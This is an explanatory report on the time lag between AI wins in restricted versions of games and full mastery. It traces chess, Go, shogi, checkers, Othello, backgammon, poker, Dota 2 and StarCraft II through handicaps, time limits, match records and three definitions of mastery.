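# How long restricted AI game milestones took to become unrestricted mastery

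## What counts as a restricted win, and what counts as unrestricted mastery?

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, because games have fixed rules, a clear winner and very good human players to measure a program against. In many games, a program first beat strong players in a version that was easier for the machine. A win at the full game came later, or has not come at all. Popular histories tend to reduce this story to a few famous days, such as the one in 1997 when a computer beat the world chess champion. The time between the two wins matters to anyone who sees a narrow AI success and wonders how soon a general one will follow.

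In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, or hero, with its own abilities. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program from the AI company OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none in a restricted version of the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system and its limits. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed several items that let one player control many units at once. Hand-written scripts, not the trained network, decided the order in which heroes bought their equipment.

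A restricted win is a publicised AI victory over strong human players in a version of the game that is easier for the machine. Unrestricted mastery means beating the best human players under standard rules, that is, in the full game as top human players compete in it, with its normal length, options and number of players. The lag is the time between the two. These definitions leave open which departures from the normal game count as restrictions and how convincing the later victory has to be.

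### How a game becomes easier for the machine

Organisers can restrict a game by removing part of it. Shrinking the hero pool (the set of characters a team may choose from) from 117 to 17 cuts the number of possible line-ups by a much larger factor than the number of heroes. Two teams fill ten places from the pool, so the number of line-ups is the number of ways to choose ten heroes and then split them five and five. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, gives 4.9 million line-ups for 17 heroes and about 214 billion for 40. The same formula gives roughly 22 quadrillion for 117. OpenAI Five learned by self-play (playing against copies of itself), and a program that learns this way needs practice that carries over to whatever line-up it meets. Go, the board game in which two players surround territory with stones,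 also has a smaller version, played on a 9×9 board. As *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* recounts, some programs won a share of their 9×9 games against professionals while the best programs on the full 19×19 board were still at amateur level.

A handicap gives the weaker side a head start without changing the rules. In Go, the weaker side starts with extra stones on the board. In 2012 the program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya twice, once with a five-stone handicap and once with four.

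Short time limits are a less obvious kind of help for a program. They weaken a human much more than a program that finds strong moves in seconds. In *go lives*, Lantz describes casual games on a Go server where professionals challenge the program FineArt at one minute a move. FineArt wins around 90% of them, even though it gives its opponents two stones.

Games are also simpler with fewer players. In 2017 an OpenAI program beat Dendi, one of the best Dota 2 players, one against one, although the game is built for teams of five. Poker programs likewise started with heads-up games, which have only two players, before moving to a table of six. In a heads-up game a program can aim for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no single opponent can profit against over time. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, Pluribus, the program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, could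 not rely on one.

Direct access to game data is the restriction that people argue about most. At every step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing the state of the game, all at once, whereas a human looks at a screen and has to click around to see some of the same information. Berner and colleagues did not think this biased the comparison much, but *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) quotes a magazine article that called the program's advantages "basically cheating". There is some evidence from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies in real time. AlphaStar, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the professional MaNa five times in a row with a view of the whole map, then lost to him when it had to move a camera around the map as humans do. The camera may not explain the whole loss, because that version had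 only half the training time, as Korzekwa (2019) notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

The last two kinds concern the match more than the game. One is playing very few games. A program as strong as its opponents will beat them 2–0 a quarter of the time, so the score against OG is weak evidence by itself. Berner and colleagues recognized this and opened the program to the public for four days, during which it played 7,257 games. Samples this large are rare against professionals. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts eight matches for OpenAI Five and eleven for AlphaStar.

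The other is giving opponents no time to study the program. Top players prepare for each other by studying each other's old games. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov complained that IBM should have released the machine's earlier games before the match. Deep Blue's team had prepared openings with Kasparov in mind, but none of that preparation came up in play. Korzekwa reports that MaNa and his fellow professional TLO faced eleven different versions of AlphaStar across eleven games, so what they learned about one version may not have helped much against the next.

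### Help for the machine and limits on it

Other match conditions favor the human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games in July 2026 against KataGo, a leading Go program. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while he was thinking. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin lost the first game and won the next two. This result does not show that the machine lost its mastery. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the match used a handicap because humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms.

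Only a condition that helps the machine can start a lag between a restricted win and unrestricted mastery. A condition helps the machine if the humans would gain from dropping it. The small hero pool in Dota 2 meets this test, because going back to 117 heroes would help the human players. Shin's two-stone handicap against KataGo does not, because removing the stones would help KataGo. Dropping a condition that holds the machine back doesn't count as progress, since the results get better without any improvement in the program.

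Caps on clicking speed are hard to classify. DeepMind limited how many actions AlphaStar could take in a given time, which is a limit on the machine, and removing it would prove nothing about strategy. But the cap was loose. Korzekwa found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270. In battles, though, it sped up, reaching about 500 actions a minute or more with perfect accuracy in every game it won against him. Human professionals in combat mostly peak between 200 and 350. So the cap itself doesn't start the lag between a restricted win and unrestricted mastery, but any superhuman speed it still allows helps the machine. If a program keeps winning after its makers tighten the cap to human levels, that counts as progress.

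Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a match between a human and a machine can be unfair, including computing power, hours of practice, and emotions such as fear. They conclude that only a flesh-and-blood human could give a human a completely fair game. That seems right, but complete fairness is too strict a standard for this report, because no game would ever reach unrestricted mastery if a machine's immunity to fatigue counted as a restriction. This report therefore counts only what organisers can change by altering the game or the terms of the match, such as the hero pool, the clock, the data feed and the release of old games. It doesn't count human nerves or the hundreds of years of simulated play behind each of the AlphaStar versions that beat MaNa.

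### Three finish lines

People who say that AI "mastered" a game can mean quite different things, and the strictest meaning can come many years after the loosest. Three finish lines cover most of the range:

- Finish line A: a program wins a match against a reigning champion, or an equivalent opponent, under standard rules.
- Finish line B: no restriction that helps the machine remains, and a program has repeated the result.
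- Finish line C: humans can no longer find an exploit, meaning an unusual strategy that reliably beats the program although it would fail against good human players.

Deep Blue crossed line A in 1997, when it beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ under tournament rules. It did not reach line B, because it won only one narrow match against an opponent who had no earlier games to study. OpenAI Five did not reach even line A, because its hero pool was restricted. The record in Go is clearer. Programs beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both in even games.

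Repeated results also let people estimate a player's strength, usually as an Elo rating. The rating rises when the player scores better than expected and falls when the player scores worse. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. With a win worth 1 and a draw ½, a player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent should therefore average about 0.76.

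Elo is useful for line B but can badly mislead about line C. A single rating scale assumes that if one player beats a second, and the second beats a third, then the first will beat the third. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human, yet amateurs could beat their program. No single set of ratings can describe these results. Human experts also learned to copy the program's strategy without a computer's help.

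A win rate also doesn't show whether an opponent can bring about the losses. One reply to the forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* gives the example of a program that wins 95% of its games. If the other 5% are scattered accidents, the program is very strong. If they lie in a part of the game that an opponent can steer towards, a clever opponent can get there every time. The post itself proposes four stages of AI performance: subhuman, superhuman, an "adversarial" stage in which people find exploits, and a final stage in which exploits no longer work. Lines A and B both fall within its superhuman stage, and line C marks the start of its final stage.

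Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, define line C more exactly by calling a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. Go programs still failed that test after three different defences had been tried. Cepheus, a poker program that the University of Alberta completed in 2015, is a rare example of a program with nothing left to exploit. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes it as unbeatable at limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. But limit hold'em is a simplified form of the game, and each line includes the demands of the one before it, so Cepheus does not put poker as a whole past line C.

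### When the clock starts and stops

A lag starts on the day a program first wins a publicised game or match against professionals, or players of similar strength, with at least one restriction that helps the machine. This is the day of play, even if the result is announced later. AlphaStar, for example, won its matches on 12 and 19 December 2018, but DeepMind kept them secret until 24 January 2019.

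The lag for line A ends with the last game of the winning match, and the lag for line B ends with the match that repeats the result. Line C is harder to date because nobody can observe the absence of an exploit. A mathematical solution settles the date. Without one, the date is the point after which serious, open attempts to beat the program have kept failing, and it remains provisional. Anyone who claimed after Ke Jie's defeat in 2017 that Go had passed line C would have had to withdraw the claim in 2022. A game that has not reached a given line by December 2026 is an open case, and its lag is "at least" the time so far.

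These choices can change the answer several-fold, as poker shows. If the finish is Pluribus's 2019 win at six-player no-limit hold'em, the most widely played form of the game, in which a player may bet everything at any moment, the lag depends on which earlier win is the start. It is two years from 2017, when Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four professionals at heads-up (two-player) no-limit. It is more than a decade from the win by Polaris, a program the University of Alberta developed in 2007, over a team of six professionals at limit hold'em. Someone who regards heads-up no-limit as the full game would use Libratus's win as the finish, and the two-year lag would disappear.

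All of these counts are valid. Between Libratus and Pluribus, programs had to learn to handle extra players; between Polaris and Pluribus, they also had to learn to handle free bet sizes. A lag reflects how far the restricted version was from the full game as much as the speed of progress, so the figure means little without its starting win and end point. Where a game has several restricted wins, the earliest is the default start, because choosing a later one after the fact can make the lag as short as one likes.

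## How long did chess and the older board games take?

The most important restriction in chess was the time limit. In classical chess each side has hours to think, in rapid roughly 10 to 60 minutes, and in blitz about five minutes or less. This report treats classical chess as the standard game because it traditionally decides the world title. Programs beat grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, in single games and in faster games well before they could win a classical match against the world champion.

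| Date | Program and opponent | Clock | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1988 | Deep Thought v. Bent Larsen | classical, one tournament game | 1–0 |
| May 1994 | Fritz 3 v. Garry Kasparov | blitz, one tournament game | 1–0 |
| August 1994 | ChessGenius v. Kasparov | rapid | 1½–½ |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue v. Kasparov | classical | 2–4 |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue v. Kasparov | classical | 3½–2½ |
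| October 2002 | Deep Fritz v. Vladimir Kramnik | classical | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Deep Junior v. Kasparov | classical | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz v. Kasparov | classical | 2–2 |
| June 2005 | Hydra v. Michael Adams | classical | 5½–½ |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik | classical | 4–2 |

### From one game to a match

Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues built Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University. No computer had won a regular tournament game against a grandmaster until Deep Thought defeated Larsen, who was Danish. It also shared first place in that tournament, ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal. Eleven months later Kasparov played it twice and won both games.

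Kasparov's first losses to programs came in fast games. In May 1994 Fritz 3 beat him in a blitz game in Munich and tied with him for first place, although he won the play-off. That August ChessGenius knocked him out of a rapid event in London, then lost to Viswanathan Anand in the next round. The programs of the time were weaker than these results suggest. In the Harvard Cup, a series of six events between 1989 and 1995 that set grandmasters against programs, the grandmasters outscored the programs every time, winning the last event 23½ to 12½.

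Hsu's group moved to IBM, where it built Deep Blue. On 10 February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of its match with Kasparov, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a classical game. Kasparov then won three of the next five games and drew the other two. In the 1997 rematch he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth after an early blunder.

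In 2002 and 2003, programs on commercially available computers drew three classical matches against Kramnik and Kasparov, scoring 9 points out of 18. Programs pulled ahead from 2004. They won two team events in Bilbao against elite grandmasters, by 8½–3½ and 8–4. Hydra, a machine with 64 processors, decisively beat Adams, who ranked seventh in the world, and Deep Fritz then beat Kramnik, the reigning champion. Across those four events the programs took 26 of 36 points, equivalent to a lead of about 166 Elo points over their opponents.

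Chess programs reached finish line A (beating the champion) on 11 May 1997, eight and a half years after Larsen's loss in November 1988. They reached line B (repeating the result without help) on 5 December 2006, 18 years after his loss. The only restriction on Larsen's game was that it was a single game. If a short clock seems a more natural restriction, the starting point can be the blitz game of May 1994, which gives lags of three years to line A and twelve and a half to line B.

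The start could also be set earlier. David Levy, an International Master (one title below grandmaster), lost a game to Northwestern University's Chess 4.7 in 1978, though he won the match 3½–1½. Counting him as a professional would add ten years to both lags, but few players at his level made a living from chess, so 1988 seems the better start.

Ratings also give 2006 as the year for line B. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that the top program on a Swedish rating list passed the top human that year, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. The Swedish list is based mostly on games between programs, so the 51-point gap is not very reliable, but the date matches Kramnik's defeat. AI Impacts also warns that the 1997 result does not show Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

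### What the 1997 match could prove

IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, but he had none of Deep Blue's recent ones. He also objected to the rule that let IBM change the program between games. After the second game he suspected that a strong human had chosen some of the moves, which IBM denied. IBM refused to give him the machine's log files at the time but published them later. It declined his request for a rematch and dismantled the machine.

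There has never been much evidence for the accusation of cheating. A better reason to doubt that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov is that the match lasted only six games. If two players are equally strong and draw half their games, each will win a six-game match about 39% of the time, and they will tie about 23% of the time. A score of 3½–2½ is therefore fairly common between equals. Over the two Deep Blue matches, Kasparov was ahead 6½–5½.

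The lack of earlier Deep Blue games to study probably mattered too, and Kramnik's 2002 match against Deep Fritz gives a rough idea of how much. Kramnik had a copy of the program to practise against for several months, and its makers froze the code before the match. If a game went past 56 moves, he could adjourn overnight and analyse the position with his copy. He won two games by playing for long-term advantages that the program's search could not detect, and the match finished 4–4. This comparison is only suggestive, because Deep Fritz was a different program on much weaker hardware than Deep Blue.

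In 2006 Kramnik again had the program in advance, and during the games he could see its opening book, the stored moves it plays at the start, on a screen. He still lost the match, with two losses and four draws. One of the losses came from overlooking a checkmate in one move, so the score somewhat exaggerates the gap between them. But because the conditions favored him so heavily, this match is a much better marker of mastery than Deep Blue's famous 1997 win over Kasparov.

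### Why speed favours the machine

A chess program works by looking ahead, and each extra half-move (a move by one side) takes many times more computation than the last, because a typical position has around 35 legal moves. Programs of the Deep Blue era used a search method called alpha-beta, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice and at its best cuts the multiplier to about six. A program given five minutes instead of two hours has 24 times less time, so with a multiplier of six it loses fewer than two half-moves of depth.

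Strong players usually see a good move quickly and spend the rest of their time checking that it doesn't fail to some tactic. In a blitz game they have to skip most of the checking. This hurts them more than the shorter time hurts a program, because one tactical slip against a program normally loses the game.

Anand's 1998 match with the program Rebel 10 shows the pattern on a small scale, though eight games are too few to prove anything on their own. Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost the four blitz games 3–1 and the two 15-minute games 1½–½, but won the two classical games 1½–½.

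A better estimate comes from recent games in which a program starts without one of its rooks. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of results for the program Leela, which moved at blitz speed in both. Against players from the world's top 50 who had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, Leela performed at a rating of 2909. When its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, it performed at 2321. The difference of about 600 points is nearly all due to the humans' extra time. A player who would break even with Leela when given the longer time would score about 3% with the shorter one.

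That figure has some problems, because the two groups of opponents were very different and the slow games involved many improving juniors whose official ratings were probably too low. Leela Chess Zero also notes that the usual estimate of the gap between blitz and classical play is nearer 500 points, and suggests that starting a piece ahead widens it. By either number, blitz is a large restriction, which helps explain why Kasparov could lose to a program in blitz three years before he lost a classical match.

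### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Matches on equal terms between people and chess programs are no longer very informative, so organisers now start the program with less material. The size of this handicap measures how far ahead the programs are. In 2008 it was about a pawn. Rybka, then the leading program, lost narrowly to Vadim Milov, the world number 28, in games where he had an extra pawn and the first move, and again in games where he had a rook against a bishop or knight. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon started a knight ahead of the program Komodo and won 5–1.

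Leela is an open-source chess program based on DeepMind's published work on AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches at fast time limits in which Leela gave knight odds. In March 2024 David Navara beat an early version, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. Leela's developers then trained a separate network for games in which it starts a piece down. In December 2024 Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, won only one game against it, lost six and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes another early test, played at 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move, in which Leela won 14 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, lost two and drew two.

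Joel Benjamin played the first classical test against Leela in January 2025, with an extra knight and an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move. He had been the top scorer in the last three Harvard Cups and had advised IBM before the 1997 match. He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to the program's operator, quoted in Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. He was rated 2473 at the time, far below the world's best.

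Leela spent only about a second on each move. Its operator Larry Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster, explained in the same forum thread that more time would have made it play worse. If the search goes too deep, it finds that every move loses against perfect play, so the program picks the move that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. A shallower search lets it try moves that are objectively bad but hard for a human to answer. The operators raised the search limit by 50% after the first day because Benjamin had enough time to see further than the opponent they had tuned it for.

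At blitz speed, the best players in the world do much worse than Benjamin did. Kaufman reports that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the official rankings, lost 8½–½ with an extra knight. Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that a few weeks later Nakamura lost 9½–4½ with an extra rook, even though he also had the first move in eight of the fourteen games.

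In the largest test of slow games so far, on 29 November 2025, players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela online for prize money. Their average rating was 2166, which is strong club level, and two were International Masters. In 31 games with an extra rook, the humans won five, drew eight and lost 18. Every winner played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another program, so even an extra rook left very little room for error. In March 2026 Leela played without its queen against opponents who started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced a $300 prize for the first titled player to win more blitz games than they lost. Titled players played more than 400 games at the slowest permitted speed, three minutes plus one second a move, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

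From these results, Leela Chess Zero's developers estimate that a classical match with an extra rook would be fair for a player rated about 2400, and with an extra knight for one rated about 2600. The rook estimate is based on 31 games. The knight estimate is less certain because it relies on Benjamin's eight games, two more in Jerusalem and many faster games. The developers made both estimates themselves, although the games are public. If 2600 is right, a player rated 2800 would still be a clear favourite with an extra knight. So Leela's margin over the very best humans is a bit less than a knight in slow chess and more than a rook in blitz.

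These games are also some evidence on line C, the one about exploits. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions is Ruslan Ponomariov's over Fritz on 21 November 2005. Few serious even matches have followed Kramnik's, so the lack of human wins after 2006 is weaker evidence than it looks. But many people have looked for weaknesses in Leela while starting a piece ahead, in more than a million games by December 2025. One of them, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, tries to block the whole board and then shuffle his pieces. In the thread about Nakamura's match, he reported that he drew five of 14 games when starting a rook ahead and lost the other nine. The provisional date for chess on line C is 2006, the same as on line B.

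### Backgammon

Backgammon players roll dice to race their pieces around a board. The day after Luigi Villa won the 1979 world championship in Monte Carlo, he lost a $5,000 match 7–1 to BKG 9.8, a program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon. It was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at a board game, though Villa made better moves and BKG had luckier rolls. The score counted points, and one game can be worth several, although Engadget's *AIs are better gamers than us, but that’s OK* calls it an eight-game match.

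BKG's match was restricted to seven points. Online backgammon servers have long used a formula to estimate how match length affects the result. If the weaker player is D rating points behind in a match to N points, their chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(D√N/2000)). On the scale that modern players use, an advanced player is roughly 300 points behind a world champion. Such a player would win a seven-point match about 29% of the time, and a 25-point match, the length of the 2006 championship final, about 15% of the time. A decent program could therefore have won BKG's match with some luck.

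Backgammon programs became strong by learning from games. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network called Neurogammon on 400 games that he had played against himself, and in 1989 it played like an intermediate human. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by self-play and reached the level of a world-class tournament player by 1992. In 1993 it lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

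No famous match marks when backgammon programs moved ahead of human players, so line A has no exact date. Parity took 13 years, from 1979 to 1992. Mastery took at most 30 years, to the release of the program eXtreme Gammon in 2009. Players now grade themselves by how far their choices fall short of that program's. The top grade, for world-champion play, requires losing no more than 0.005 of a point per decision on average.

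### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's. In 1980 a program called The Moor won one game of six against the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue. Engadget lists this among the early landmarks, though The Moor lost the match heavily. In August 1997 Logistello, a program by Michael Buro, beat the champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0.

The lag to line A is 17 years. Logistello's 6–0 win over Murakami came three months after Deep Blue's match win and is far stronger evidence, because a given side would win 6–0 only once in 64 matches between equal players who never draw. The match was never repeated at that level, so on a strict reading line B rests on one event, but I know of no one who disputes that Logistello was stronger. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a computation showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, which would put line C 43 years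 after The Moor's win.

### Checkers

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved through practice, partly against itself. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a good player but not a contender for the world title, though IBM presented him as one of the country's foremost players. Four years later the program played eight games against two title contenders, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost them all.

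The next serious attempt was Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began in 1989. In 1992 it played Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in a career of nearly 50 years. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. They met again in 1994 and drew the first six games, but Tinsley then withdrew because he was ill, and Chinook took the title by forfeit. He died the following year, so we don't know whether Chinook would have beaten him.

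In January 1995 Chinook defended its title against Don Lafferty, the strongest remaining human, with one win and 31 draws. Although the margin was a single game, that is a reasonable date for line A, and it gives a lag of about 32 years from Samuel's program. If Nealey was too weak to count, the starting point becomes Chinook's first win over Tinsley in 1992, and the lag is less than three years.

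Checkers is the only case here where line C has a firm date. In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved, with Chinook's help, that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A program that follows the proof cannot lose. The proof came 45 years after Samuel's win and 12 years after the match with Lafferty.

### Shogi

Shogi, or Japanese chess, is harder for programs to search than chess, mainly because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In 2005 the Japan Shogi Association told professionals not to play programs in public without its permission, so for years there were few official games by which to judge the programs' strength.

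In October 2010 the shogi system Akara, which combined the votes of four programs, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the leading women players, with three hours a side. In 2013 the program Ponanza beat Shinichi Sato, the first active professional to lose an official even game to a program. Ponanza then beat Takayuki Yamasaki 2–0 in 2016. In April and May 2017 it beat Amahiko Sato 2–0 while he held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi.

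Six years and seven months passed between Akara's win and Sato's second loss. A 2–0 score is weak evidence by itself, but Ponanza won all four of its games against two strong professionals in 2016 and 2017, which a player of equal strength would do about once in 16 attempts. The main remaining restriction was thinking time. Sato had five hours a game, compared with nine in a Meijin title match, and more time might have helped him. The organisers ended the series after 2017, so nobody tested this. By the end of that year, AlphaZero was beating the best shogi programs after a few hours of training.

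## How long did Go take, from small boards and handicaps to even games?

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19×19 lines, and a player captures stones by filling every empty point next to them. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, against 35 in chess, and no simple measure like chess's piece count shows who is ahead, so the search methods that won at chess worked poorly in Go. In November 1997, six months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to win two games out of three against trainee professionals in their early teens.

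### Small boards and handicap stones

A 9×9 board has 81 points instead of the full board's 361. Games are short, and there is room for only one or two fights at a time. On the full board, several fights go on at once and affect each other.

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on a full-size board. The number of stones needed for a close game measures the gap between the players. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for about one rank, so a player three ranks stronger gives three stones. Each stone removed reduces the restriction, and a game with no handicap stones is even.

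*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, describes two corrections the scale needs. First, White gets about seven points, called komi, in an even game to make up for Black's first move. Handicap games normally drop the komi, so a handicap of n stones is worth only about n − ½. Second, professional ranks are closer together than amateur ones, at about a third of a stone each, so a win over a 1-dan professional, the lowest rank, is worth 2⅔ stones less than the same win over a 9-dan, the highest.

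From 1985 to 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan ran a yearly computer Go tournament and let the winner play three strong young players, with a separate prize at each handicap. According to computer-go.info, programs won the 17-stone prize in 1991, the 15- and 13-stone prizes in 1995 and the 11-stone prize in 1997. No program won the nine-stone prize or the 40 million Taiwanese dollars offered for winning an even match.

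### From nine stones to four

Programs first beat professionals on the small board. In June 2007 the French program MoGo won one of three fast 9×9 games against Guo Juan, a 5-dan professional, but it is unclear from the record whether she played without komi. On 22 March 2008 MoGo won one of three even 9×9 games against Catalin Taranu, also a 5-dan professional. The 2008 win is the better starting date because its conditions are known. In August 2009 Fuego became the first program to beat a 9-dan in an even 9×9 game, winning one of two against Chou Chun-Hsun.

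The programs won only single games, and professionals stayed ahead on the small board for years. Zen, a Japanese program, lost all six of its 9×9 games against three professionals in November 2012 and all four against two others in February 2014. So programs had still not mastered the easier 9×9 game shortly before they mastered the full one.

On the full board the handicap fell quickly at first. The table gives the first win over a professional at each number of stones.

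| Date | Program | Opponent | Stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan | 9 |
| 4 September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 8 |
| 14 December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1-dan | 6 |
| 3 August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6-dan | 5 |
| 17 March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | 4 |

MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer for the game against Kim. Kim put its strength at 2- or 3-dan amateur, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Crazy Stone used only an eight-core computer for its win a month later.

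After Takemiya's loss, progress stopped for three and a half years, with no program on record as having beaten a professional with fewer than four stones. In 2013 Crazy Stone and Zen each played Yoshio Ishida with four stones; one program won and the other lost. The same thing happened against Norimoto Yoda in 2014. In March 2015 Cho Chikun gave Crazy Stone three stones and won, but he lost to another program, DolBaram, after giving it four. That November Lian Xiao, a 7-dan, gave DolBaram four stones and then five and won both games, but lost when he gave it six.

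### Random playouts and neural networks

The rise and the stall both have a lot to do with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted in 2006. To judge a move, the program plays the game out to the end many times, with both sides choosing moves largely at random, and counts its wins. Programs used this count because nobody knew how to write rules for judging positions.

The program gives some moves more of these playouts than others. At each position, the standard version picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, w is how many of them were wins, N is the number that have gone through the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, one move has 60 wins from 100 playouts, and another has 5 wins from 10. The first move scores about 0.82 and the second about 1.19, so the program tries the second,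 which has had fewer playouts. It then adds the new position to its tree, updates the counts along the path and repeats. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Programmers can split this work among many processors, so faster hardware began to help again after several years in which it had made little difference. But random playouts make systematic errors. Some groups of stones are safe only if their owner answers each threat with one particular move. A strong player always finds that move, but random playouts usually miss it and so count the safe group as lost. Running more playouts mostly repeats the error. The programs' developers understood this weakness well by 2009 but could not fix it.

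Late in 2014, programmers began adding deep neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, to Go programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo used two kinds. A policy network, trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on a Go server, proposed likely moves, so the search could ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves. A value network, trained on games the system played against itself, estimated the chance of winning directly from the position, and AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a playout.

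### AlphaGo's four results

On 5–9 October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, 5–0 in formal games with an hour each. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board. They also played five informal games at about 30 seconds a move, and Fan won two. This is surprising, because short time limits help machines a great deal in chess, but five games can't establish much. On the scale above, a 2-dan is about 2⅓ stones weaker than a 9-dan, so the result did not show that AlphaGo could beat the best players.

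DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. On 9–15 March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by 4–1 in games with two hours per player. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected 78th move, after which AlphaGo made a string of poor moves and resigned. Fortune (2016) reported that Lee admitted underestimating the program, and that DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis said the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games about 19% of the time, so the match alone was only moderate evidence that AlphaGo was stronger.

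The other two results removed most of the doubt. Around New Year 2017, an improved version played fast online games against leading professionals, at first anonymously, and won 60 without a loss. The short time limits helped the program, but each side had three hours in its match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo won the first game by half a point. Two days later it had an unassailable 2–0 lead (Reuters, *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again*, 2017), and it won the third game on 27 May 2017.

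Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates top human-level play to 2017, partly because of a newer version that DeepMind described that October. It beat the version Ke had faced in 89 of 100 games. Grace argues that if the older version could win even 11% of its games against Ke, the newer one should win more than half. This assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another, which later attacks on Go programs showed to be unreliable. But given the 3–0 score against Ke and the 60 online wins, the conclusion hardly depends on this assumption.

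Go reached line A (a match win over a champion) a week short of eight years after MoGo's 9×9 win over Taranu, and line B (a repeated result with no help left) nine years and two months after it. Counting from the nine-stone handicap win over Kim, line A took seven years and seven months and line B took eight years and nine months.

### Could a line through the handicaps have predicted it?

Suppose that someone in 2012 had drawn a straight line through the six handicap wins in the table. With h for the number of stones and t for the date in years, the best-fitting line (by least squares) is

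h = 6.5 − 1.05 × (t − 2009.86)

so the handicap was shrinking by about one stone a year. An even game corresponds to h = ½, because of the half-stone correction. The line gets there when t is 2009.86 + 6/1.05, which is the summer of 2015, and it reaches zero in January 2016. AlphaGo beat Fan in October 2015 and Lee in March 2016.

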